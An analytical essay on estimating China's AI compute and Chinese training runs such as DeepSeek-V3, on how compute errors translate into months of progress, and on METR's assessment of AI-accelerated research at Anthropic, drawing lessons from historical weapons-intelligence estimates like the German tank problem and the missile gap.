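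The other official totals in the table are also assumed to be 16-bit. The June 2025 figure comes from Gu (2025), *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*, and the March 2026 figure comes from Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). The latest total and its year-on-year growth come from Yicai's *工信部：截至9月底，我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS，同比增长146%* (2026), and together they imply the September 2025 total.

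| End of | Exaflops | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 million |
| September 2025 | about 1,054 | 1.07 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.62 million |

The increase of about 540,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2025 is suspiciously large. It equals about 700,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, roughly as many AI chips as Huawei shipped in the whole year. Smuggled chips and earlier deliveries could account for some of it, but officials probably also began counting chips that were already running. The growth of about 600,000 H100e in the first half of 2026 is easier to explain. At the average performance in Epoch AI's forecast, Huawei's 572,000 accelerators would supply about 336,000 H100e, and Nvidia and smaller Chinese designers could have supplied the rest.

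Official figures differ. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that the director of the National Institute of Data Development put capacity at 2,400 exaflops in June 2026, 10% above the ministry's figure for the same date.

The official total of 1,590 exaflops is also 15 times the government's own target for AI, probably because the target was set in 32-bit operations, which AI chips perform much more slowly than 16-bit ones. According to CSET's translation of the plan, China aimed for 300 exaflops of computing power by 2025, with AI making up 35%, or about 105. A fleet of A100s rated at 1,590 exaflops at 16 bits would have only 99 at 32 bits, just short of the target.

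CSIS made a similar mistake when it compared the same plan's target with the compute of American laboratories. It credited them with 2.21 million H100s at 4 petaflops each, or 8,840 exaflops, and concluded that they had about 30 times China's target. Four petaflops is twice Epoch AI's 8-bit figure for the H100, while the target was probably 32-bit, so the ratio is meaningless.

Mismatched units produced an even larger error in April 2026. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compared the ministry's 1,882 exaflops with China's computing power in the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The Top500 uses a more demanding type of calculation. The article's own adjustment puts the ministry's figure at about 120 to 230 exaflops on that standard, which reduces the ratio from 6,000 to between about 380 and 730. Most of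 the remaining gap comes from what each total covers. The Top500 includes only machines whose owners submit results, and China had stopped submitting its most advanced ones, while the ministry counts AI computing across the country. The headline calls this compute "dark", although the ministry's total was announced at a government press conference.

Translation can cause errors too. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) reports an "overall utilization rate" of 71.4% for the country's computing facilities. The Chinese-language *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026) calls the same number 上架率, the share of racks that contain equipment, whether or not it is in use. An analyst who trusted the English version and used 71.4% in place of Corvino's 20% would conclude that China had only about 780,000 H100e.

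### One total, many owners

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had access to about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. That is nearly as much as ChinaTalk counts in all of China, where ownership is split among competing companies, local governments and universities. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* attributes fragmented infrastructure and idle data centers to competition between governments and speculative building.

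China had 42 clusters of at least 10,000 AI chips at the end of 2025, according to 高. By June 2026, it had 52 facilities above that size, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). If each of the 42 clusters had exactly 10,000 chips, together they would hold about 9% of the 4.8 million chips in ChinaTalk's count. Their true share is higher because some clusters are larger.

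The government wants to connect this scattered hardware but can so far direct little of it. *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (高, 2025) reports that the national system could monitor 857 exaflops in December 2025 and assign work to 96. If these are 16-bit figures, the system could assign work to 6% of the official total, or about 97,000 H100e. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) quotes an engineer at a government research academy as saying that the focus of policy has shifted from building facilities to whether their resources can be "perceived, scheduled and ultimately used."

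CSIS argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one laboratory, and believes China can already build clusters of 100,000 chips. ChinaTalk thinks this concentration would be difficult because Chinese companies compete so fiercely. The government can assign only a small share of compute, which supports ChinaTalk's view for now. But the government could also concentrate compute without the national system, by sending new chips to a single site.

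The difference greatly affects how large a training run could be. If China's five largest AI companies shared Corvino's 128,000 training H100e equally, each would have about 26,000. Running at 40% of their 16-bit peak for 90 days, those chips could perform about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The 1.8 million H100e inside China could perform about 5.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in the same time, 70 times as much, but only if one developer controlled all of them and could link them well enough to train a single model.

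## From compute to model capability

Even an exact count of a developer's chips would not be enough to determine how good its models are. Their quality also depends on how much of the hardware the developer used for a single training run and how much capability it got from that computation. DeepSeek has published enough about one of its runs to test the arithmetic. The dispute over what that run cost also shows how easily people confuse the cost of one run with the cost of everything a company owns.

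### Two formulas for one training run

To process one token, a language model's chips do one multiplication and one addition for each parameter in use. A parameter is one of the numbers that training adjusts. Working out the adjustments takes about four more operations per parameter, so:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

This formula requires no knowledge of the hardware. The calculation from hardware multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the utilization, or fraction of the peak achieved. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) contains the inputs for both calculations. The V3 model has 671 billion parameters divided among many blocks called experts, but each token passes through only a few of them and uses 37 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8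 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. An analyst who used all 671 billion parameters would get a figure about 18 times as high.

Training took 2.788 million H800 hours in total, or about 57 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips. Processing the 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million of those hours. Dividing the FLOP by those hours gives each chip's average speed, which was 35% of the H800's peak at 16-bit precision. But DeepSeek did part of the work with 8-bit numbers, which the chip can process twice as fast, and the average speed was only 17% of the 8-bit peak. Epoch AI assumed a slower version of the H800 and got 23%.

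For an outsider who knows only the hardware, the estimate depends on which peak they use. Assuming 40% of the 16-bit peak for 57 days gives 4.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is about 20% too high, while assuming 40% of the 8-bit peak gives 2.4 times the true figure.

Utilization was low mainly because the experts were on different chips. Each token went to eight experts in each of 58 layers, and Epoch AI calculated that just sending the data to them once would have kept the network busy for more than 11 days. The full training needed several such transfers, which together would have taken longer than the whole run. DeepSeek avoided this by sending data while the chips were calculating and by placing experts that often worked together close to each other. A less skilled team with the same chips would have needed longer.

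The cluster was also small. Epoch AI allows 1,390 watts for each H100 and the equipment around it. At that rate, 2,048 chips need less than 3 MW, or about 4 MW with cooling. That is far below the 50 to 100 MW at which the Federation of American Scientists considers satellite analysis practical.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek multiplied its 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour and got $5.576 million. It warned in the same paper that this excluded earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. The figure became famous in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3. R1 reasons at length before answering and roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in tests. Much of the public discussion treated "$6 million" as the cost of catching up with the leading American laboratories.

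*DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, January 31, 2025) estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. About 10,000 were H100s and 10,000 were H800s, and DeepSeek had ordered many of the much weaker H20s, so the total was not equivalent to 50,000 H100s. heise online's *DeepSeek* gives a total of about 60,000 because it includes 10,000 older A100s, which DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, bought before the export controls. DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared the chips, which were spread across several locations and were also used to serve customers and run trading software.

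| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $5.576 million | Rent for V3's final training | DeepSeek |
| About $1 million | Chip time to turn V3 into R1 | Epoch AI |
| About $90 million | Buying 2,048 chips at the H100's original retail price of $44,000 | Calculated from Epoch AI's price |
| $1.6 billion | All the servers DeepSeek could use | Patel and colleagues |
| $944 million | Operating those servers | Patel and colleagues |

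These amounts measure different things, so they do not contradict one another, but many people compared them as if they were equivalent. Windows Central wrote that R1 had cost the company "a whopping $1.6 billion in hardware," which attributes every server to one model. Wccftech put the true spending at about 400 times what the markets had first believed, which is roughly the sum of the last two rows divided by $6 million. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was more accurate. In a press report that Tsai (2025) quotes, he called the cost claim "exaggerated and a little bit misleading" because DeepSeek seemed to have reported only the final round of training.

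A company can own 50,000 chips and train a model on 2,048 of them. The 20,000 H100s and H800s alone would provide 175 million chip-hours a year, and DeepSeek-V3's final training used 1.6% of that. The rest would have been available for experiments, serving customers and trading.

Confusing the two numbers leads to large errors in estimates of capability. If the other 30,000 chips were H20s, the 50,000 chips equal about 24,500 H100e. An analyst who assigned them all to one run, at 40% of their 16-bit peak for 90 days, would estimate 7.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, 23 times the compute used to train V3. The opposite mistake is to assume that anyone with 2,048 chips could have built V3. Patel and colleagues report that one of its innovations, a way of compressing the data the model stores about a conversation, took a team several months to develop.

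Some observers also suspected that DeepSeek had understated the run itself. ChinaTalk raised the reported chip-hours by half because Chinese laboratories benefit from appearing efficient and appearing to need few restricted chips. Epoch AI found no evidence of underreporting, and its argument is stronger. It estimated utilization at 23%, which is unimpressive, so the disclosed hours are if anything high for a model of this design. Anyone can confirm the number of parameters because DeepSeek published the model's weights, the trained values of its parameters, but the number of tokens is harder to confirm. If DeepSeek had understated tokens and hours by the same proportion, utilization would look the same and this check would not detect the understatement.

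### The chips behind later Chinese models

The next dispute was about which chips DeepSeek and its rivals were using. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek had built its new model with thousands of chips that smugglers took apart abroad and brought into China (China Money Network, *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips*, 2026). Nvidia said this account "seems far-fetched" and that it had seen no evidence for it. In July 2026 the US government alleged that another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, had bought systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips and rented time on foreign clouds (Ferreira, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, 2026). The White House adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had gained access to high-end chips in Thailand.

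Technical evidence followed in November 2026 in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Before training, a developer fills a model with random numbers, which a chip generates from a starting number called a seed. The arrangement of the numbers depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Training changes the numbers but leaves faint traces of the originals. Unemployment Labs searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and arrangement for one that reproduced these traces.

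Six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell chips, including DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Earlier models from the same four companies matched Hopper chips. With so many combinations, the best accidental match would be about 8 standard deviations above the average, while the best match for each of the six was at least 49 above. The method also correctly identified the chips for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Tencent and three other Chinese developers matched Hopper, so the method does not match every developer's latest models to Blackwell.

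The match identifies only the chip that generated the starting numbers. A developer could generate them on one machine and train on others, although it is hard to see why four companies would have done so. The match also doesn't show where the chip was. Renting Blackwell chips in Malaysia or Thailand was largely unrestricted when these models came out, so the finding makes it almost certain that the companies had access to the chips but does little to show whether they were smuggled or legally rented.

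The same method supports DeepSeek's account of V3, because V3's weights match Hopper chips. It cannot distinguish an H800 from an H100 or H200, so DeepSeek could have used the banned H100s. Unemployment Labs also calculated that V3 needed 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 DeepSeek disclosed. This is weaker support, because the calculation relies on the number of training tokens, which DeepSeek also supplied. The estimate of 50,000 chips remains unconfirmed.

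Unemployment Labs estimates the size of the newer clusters with the formula based on parameters and tokens, assuming 35% utilization and usually a run of two to three months:

| Model | Fewest Blackwell chips | Best estimate | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,000 | 2,000–3,000 | 8,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 750 | 2,000–2,500 | 6,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 400 | 1,100–1,650 | 6,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 250 | 1,000–1,500 | 4,500 |
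| MiniMax-M3 | 200 | 500–600 | 2,000 |

Even 3,000 B200s would need about 6 MW and equal only about 7,500 H100e, around 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025. An estimate of the national total can therefore be off by hundreds of thousands of H100e without changing the conclusion about whether a company could train a model like Kimi K3.

Observers can also mistake the chips that run a model for the chips that trained it. TMTPost's *Deepseek决定自造“芯脏”* reports that DeepSeek moved to Huawei's Ascend chips to deploy V4. DeepSeek could still have trained the model on Blackwell chips, so the deployment is not evidence that Huawei's chips can train such a model.

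### Why equal compute gives unequal models

Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3, yet Epoch AI found that it did significantly worse in tests. An outsider who used training compute to rank the two models by capability would have put them in the wrong order.

Epoch AI attributes the difference mainly to better algorithms, which a chip count can't reveal. V3's experts let DeepSeek build a large model while training only a small part of it on each token. DeepSeek also trained the model to predict several tokens at a time, which improved its performance, and used 8-bit numbers for part of the work. Better data, which a chip count also can't reveal, may have contributed too, but Epoch AI had less information about it.

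Models can also gain capability by training on other models' output, which is called distillation. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on reasoning produced by a model from its R1 series, and Patel and colleagues believe that some of its data came from OpenAI's models. Distillation can take very little compute. Late in making R1, DeepSeek trained V3's base model on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by a reasoning model. Epoch AI estimates that they contained 6.4 billion tokens. Two passes through them would take about 2.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, less than a thousandth of V3's original training, and Epoch AI concludes that a limited amount of such training is enough to produce a competent reasoner. An outsider who counts only the student model's compute misses most of the compute behind its capability, because another developer may have trained the teacher model.

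Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and training favors the good ones, produced the teacher model. Epoch AI estimated the compute this took for R1-Zero, an early version of R1, from about 8,000 training steps, 1,024 questions per step, 64 answers per question and 4,000 tokens per answer, or about 2 trillion tokens in all. Generating and learning from each token took about 8 FLOP per active parameter, because DeepSeek's method of handling long answers requires extra arithmetic. The total was about 6.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, slightly less than a fifth of the compute used in V3's original training, yet it was enough to turn an ordinary chatbot into a reasoning model.

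The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, since Epoch AI took the numbers of questions and answers from DeepSeek's earlier work. As a check, Epoch AI priced 2 trillion tokens at what DeepSeek charged its customers and got at most $2.2 million at the full price, or $600,000 at the discounted one. Patel and colleagues argued that DeepSeek deliberately left R1's compute out of its paper because the figure would show that it had more chips than it had implied. Epoch AI's calculation makes it unlikely that the compute for the training run itself would have shown this, but the calculation doesn't cover failed experiments.

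A developer can also spend more compute when the model answers. At the rate Epoch AI assumes, R1 needs about 6 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP to write a 4,000-token answer. Generating 1,000 answers and keeping the best would take 1,000 times as much, with no additional training. This is one reason a large stock of chips can matter even to a developer whose training runs are small.

### Converting compute errors into months

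Because algorithms improve, a developer can reach the same capability with less compute each year. That gives a way to judge how much an error in a compute estimate matters:

months of progress = 12 × log(size of the error) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)

Patel and colleagues cited estimates from early 2025 that the compute needed for a given capability fell to a quarter of its previous level each year. They also cited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who thought it might be falling to a tenth. They gave no uncertainty range for either figure.

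A more recent measurement suggests that progress has sped up, at least at Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that the company's scores on an index of many tests had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

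| Yearly gain in efficiency | Twofold error | Fourfold error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 6 months | 12 months |
| 10 times | 3.6 months | 7.2 months |
| 4 times, sped up by 1.9 (about 14 times) | 3.2 months | 6.3 months |

The last row is only an illustration, because METR measured how quickly scores rose, and scores also rise when a company uses more compute. Across METR's interval, a twofold error would correspond to between 2.1 and 4 months.

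By this conversion, a fourfold error, which is typical of estimates that start from parts, corresponds to between half a year and a year of progress. The 23-fold mistake about DeepSeek would correspond to more than two years at the slowest rate in the table and about 14 months at the fastest.

The conversion assumes that the developer knows the best current methods. In early 2025 Epoch AI guessed that DeepSeek's software was about six months behind that of the leading American laboratories. If software efficiency improves fourfold per year, a developer six months behind would need twice as much compute for the same result. A secret project that cannot hire freely or discuss its work might be further behind, although it could still read published papers and copy released models.

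### What released models reveal

Once a developer releases a model, outsiders can compare it with what they inferred from the hardware.

| Evidence | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Number of parameters, design, sometimes the type of chip | Number of training tokens, earlier experiments |
| Technical paper | Tokens, chip-hours, methods | Whether the account is complete |
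| Price | Roughly the most it costs to produce an answer, if the seller isn't losing money | Profit margin, subsidies |
| Speed | Rough limits on the model's active size | How many chips serve each user |
| Test scores | Ability on those tests | Tuning to the tests, compute spent on each answer |

Many people drew the wrong conclusions about R1 from its price. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. Epoch AI doubted that R1 was much more efficient and thought the gap mostly reflected OpenAI's large profit margin. Patel and colleagues also believed that DeepSeek was selling at cost to gain customers, and they pointed out that Google had released an even cheaper reasoning model a month earlier.

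DeepSeek served R1 at about 50 tokens per second, which gives a minimum time for the model's reinforcement learning. The model must finish one round of answers before it can learn from them and begin the next, so 8,000 rounds of 4,000 tokens take at least seven to eight days at that speed. That is short enough to make Epoch AI's account of the training plausible, whereas a minimum of a year would have meant that at least one of the assumptions was wrong.

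Developers choose which test scores to publish, and this usually makes their models look better. Patel and colleagues overstated the problem when they accused DeepSeek of leaving out tests that R1 did not lead, since Epoch AI found that o1 beat R1 in six of the 11 tests for which DeepSeek gave scores for both. Epoch AI still expected o1 to be somewhat better overall because of the usual bias in such comparisons.

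### Unreleased models at American laboratories

For an unreleased model, outsiders have only as much of this evidence as the developer chooses to publish. They can often find the hardware, but three cases from 2026 show that they can infer little from it about what the models can do.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but gave it only to selected organizations because of its ability to hack software. It launched a model of the same class for general use on June 9. Anthropic's own graph of its capability index put Mythos Preview about 8 points above a model released two months before it, a gain that had previously taken about six months. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) found that the ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that it was unclear how much better the model was at finding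 flaws in practice. If efficiency improves fourfold per year, an outsider who extended the trend would have been wrong by about as much as one who estimated the developer's compute at half its true level. A chip count could not have shown that the jump would be in hacking.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts of its model's work without releasing the model. The manuscripts contained solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). These proofs are strong evidence of the model's abilities because outsiders can verify them without trusting OpenAI.

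Published results are poor evidence of how a lab achieved them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. That total implies that the model made progress on about 9% of them, a rate outsiders could not have calculated from the successes alone. But a single prompt can start anywhere from a minute to a month of computation. Without knowing the compute used per problem, an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI had a much better model or used much more compute on each answer.

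The third case concerns how much AI speeds up research inside a laboratory. Anthropic's public statements were of limited help. METR (2026) judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the staff survey was weak. Anthropic's public August report put the speedup from AI below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version the company gave a central estimate just below two but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR used figures from that version to calculate a speedup of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's indicators.

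METR could calculate this because Anthropic gave it access. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees, spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) summarized the finding as development "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago," which omits the restriction to well-specified tasks.

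When METR included models from all developers in its analysis, the speedup fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. Todd had already noticed in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index shows a different pattern from Epoch AI's. His best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more programming and other multi-step tasks.

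METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used this guess to estimate how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, arrived at 1.7 times. A simple calculation gives nearly the same result:

speedup due to AI = 1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

The same calculation gives 1.24 to 2.6 with METR's range of 1.3 to 3, and 1.32 with the figure for all developers.

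The forecasters had not expected this. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 times by November below 4%. The AI Futures Project had little evidence even on how much AI speeds up programming. A METR study found a gain of 4% to 20%, which was probably too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average speedup of four times. One of the forecasters settled on a factor of two. Programming is only part of research, so even an exact figure would not have given them the overall pace of research.

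Outsiders still cannot check METR's conclusion properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that important evidence was missing, so readers learned more than they would from an ordinary company report.

Readers of the same report disagree about whether Anthropic has passed its own early warning threshold. The threshold is met when progress runs at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently" meet the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public report that it already had. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the redacted evidence. METR's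 reviewers, who had seen it, wrote in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models may plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, almost four months before the public could read about it.

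## Weapons intelligence estimates later checked against the facts

Outsiders have rarely been able to check an estimate of hidden AI compute against the true figure. Analysts of foreign weapons have worked on a similar problem for much longer, and in several cases they later learned the true figure from captured records, satellites or inspectors. One of their estimates was within about 2% of the true figure, while one forecast was at least 20 times too high.

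### German tanks

In early 1943 analysts at the American embassy in London began to study the serial numbers on captured German equipment. If a factory numbers its tanks from 1 upward and the enemy captures them roughly at random, the highest captured number is a minimum for total production. The gaps between the captured numbers suggest how far above that minimum the total is.

Suppose soldiers capture five tanks, numbered 23, 61, 94, 118 and 150. Nobody has seen the other 145 numbers up to 150. They fall into five gaps, one before each captured number, with an average length of 29. The gap above 150 should on average be about as long, so the best estimate of the total is 150 + 29, or 179. In general:

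estimated total = highest number + (highest number − sample size) ÷ sample size

which simplifies to:

estimated total = highest number + highest number ÷ sample size − 1

An estimate from five tanks is very uncertain. If the total were 273, the chance that all five numbers would be 150 or lower is about (150 ÷ 273)<sup>5</sup>, or 5%, so the analyst can be 95% confident only that the total is below 273. With 20 captured tanks, the 95% upper limit would be 16% above the highest number.

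Ruggles and Brodie (1947), in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, compared the wartime estimates of monthly tank production with German records:

| Month | True production | Estimate from serial numbers | Conventional estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The first serial-number estimate was 39% too high, and the other two were 10% and 4% too low. The conventional estimates were between 4.5 and 8 times the true figures. Some scaled up prewar production according to British or American experience, while others started from the equipment German units were supposed to have. Spies and prisoners gave so many contradictory reports about individual factories that an analyst could find support for any number, and usually chose one that seemed reasonable.

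The formula assumes an unbroken series of serial numbers, but German tank chassis numbers had gaps. The authorities gave each tank model its own blocks of 100 numbers, and factories often changed the design before using up a block. For the Mark II tank, 42% of the chassis numbers in the sample came from the first quarter of a block and 10% from the last. If the factories always used the whole first quarter, they used about 60% of the numbers overall (25 ÷ 42), so treating the series as unbroken would have overestimated production by about two-thirds. The analysts corrected for this and checked the result against engine numbers. Gearbox numbers were easier still to use, because the gearboxes for each type of tank were numbered in only one or two unbroken series.

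Shortly before the Normandy landings, the analysts estimated production of the new Panther tank from two captured examples. Each tank had 48 wheels with rubber tires, and each tire bore its mold number. On one tank, the highest mold number in a sample of about 20 from one manufacturer was 77, so the formula gives about 80 molds. British manufacturers told the analysts how many wheels a mold could produce. After allowing for spare wheels, the analysts estimated that Germany was building 270 Panthers a month in February 1944. The true number was 276. The calculation assumed that the wheel factories were running at full capacity, but a second calculation, based on the ratio of molds to production for older tanks, gave a similar result.

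The method failed badly on assault guns, which Germany built on tank chassis. Field teams neglected them in favor of tanks, and the production estimates for 1942 and 1943 were 71% and 62% too low. An estimate based on markings on the guns themselves had put production at the right level, but the analysts did not adopt it.

Allied analysts made a different mistake with the V-1 flying bomb. Its final serial numbers were too complicated to interpret from a small sample, so they counted components instead and estimated that Germany built 18,000 bombs in June and July 1944. Germany probably completed no more than 6,000, because it was short of sheet metal for the final assembly. The low launch rate conflicted with the estimate, but nobody could explain the discrepancy during the war. An analyst would make the same mistake by estimating Huawei's AI chip output from its supply of dies without checking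 whether it has enough memory to finish the chips.

### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. US intelligence agencies then had to forecast how many ICBMs it would deploy. The internal CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) gives their joint estimates:

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
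| December 1957 | 500 missiles possible between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers already operational |

Even the last estimate was somewhat high. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* reports that the Soviet Union had deployed only two ICBMs by the end of 1960. It attributes the forecast of 500 to the Air Force and says that in late 1957 the CIA forecast 100 by 1960, 50 times the actual number.

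The agencies had good evidence that the missile worked. They monitored the Soviet test range and believed they had detected nearly all successful launches. But in a February 1961 briefing note for the CIA's director, Sherman Kent called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal." The analysts would have preferred to give no numbers, but felt the threat was so serious that they had to provide them.

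American analysts reasoned, correctly, that a lack of firm evidence of Soviet ICBM deployment did not mean there was none, because they could not effectively search most of the country. But the lack of evidence did not support a high estimate either. The analysts based their numbers on what they thought Soviet industry could build and on how useful the missiles would be for threatening American bases. The Soviet government had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of the cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better model. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but different assumptions, and their ICBM estimates were more accurate.

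Public debate made the error worse. Until January 1960, US officials presented the number of missiles the Soviet Union could build, and politicians compared it with the number the United States planned to build. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were producing missiles "like sausages." The US Air Force, which stood to gain from a larger threat, consistently gave the highest forecasts.

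Overhead photographs eventually settled the question. The first successful CORONA spy satellite, in August 1960, reduced the uncertainty, but Day writes in *Of myths and missiles* that only a mission in late 1961 definitively proved that the unexplored parts of Siberia were not filled with ICBMs. ICBM sites of that period suited this kind of search because they were large, fixed and outdoors.

### Iraq before 1991

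In November 1990 US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had detected no formal, coordinated program, according to the *Case Study* in the 2005 report of the WMD Commission, a US presidential commission. After the Gulf War, United Nations inspectors discovered a program with an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Davis and Kay, who both took part in the inspections, estimated in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that Iraq was 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb. The American target list at the start of the air war had included two nuclear sites, but inspectors eventually found more than 20, according to *Early Western Assessments* from the Federation of American Scientists.

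To make bomb material, Iraq had to enrich uranium by increasing the share of its rare form. Western experts looked mainly for gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that require specialized parts. Iraq was also working on centrifuges but relied mainly on electromagnetic separation, which uses very large magnets. American analysts had discounted this method because it had been slow and inefficient when the United States used it in the 1940s, according to the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991).

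The old method was also easier to hide from anyone who tracked purchases. Davis and Kay write that export controls did not cover the materials, machine tools or electronics it needed. Iraq ordered the iron for its magnets from abroad in rough shapes unlikely to raise suspicion, then did the precise machining at home.

American analysts had seen the main production site, Tarmiya, during the war, but thought it might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. Its electricity came through an underground line, and it had no visible military defenses or rows of fences because the surrounding area was a closed military zone. Inspectors soon ruled out both explanations. They noticed that the main building stood between two others with 132 one-megawatt transformers, which suggested electromagnetic separation. An engineer who had fled Iraq described the project, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed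 a convoy of about 100 trucks removing equipment.

International inspectors had been visiting Iraq's declared reactors for years, but under the rules of the time they checked only declared nuclear material.

Tarmiya was far from full production when the war began, with only eight of its 70 planned separators running. Iraq declared that the plant had produced about 600 grams of uranium, enriched to an average of only 4%. Some early reactions overestimated the program. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported in July that knowledgeable people believed Iraq would have tested a bomb by the end of that year without the war. By Davis and Kay's estimate, Iraq would not have had the material for a bomb by then.

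### The aluminum tubes, 2002

In 2001 the United States learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, and obtained samples from an intercepted shipment. The CIA concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were more likely for artillery rockets. In October 2002 most intelligence agencies sided with the CIA and called the tubes "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for banned weapons, found no attempt to rebuild the program since 1991. It concluded that Iraq had wanted the tubes for 81-millimeter rockets.

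The agencies could have found this out before the war. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and alloy as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The Army's experts thought the tubes were very unlikely to be for rockets, but they did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rocket. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

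The quantity of tubes was also odd. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges of this size to make material for one bomb a year, but it was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, more than any country trying to acquire the bomb had ever run.

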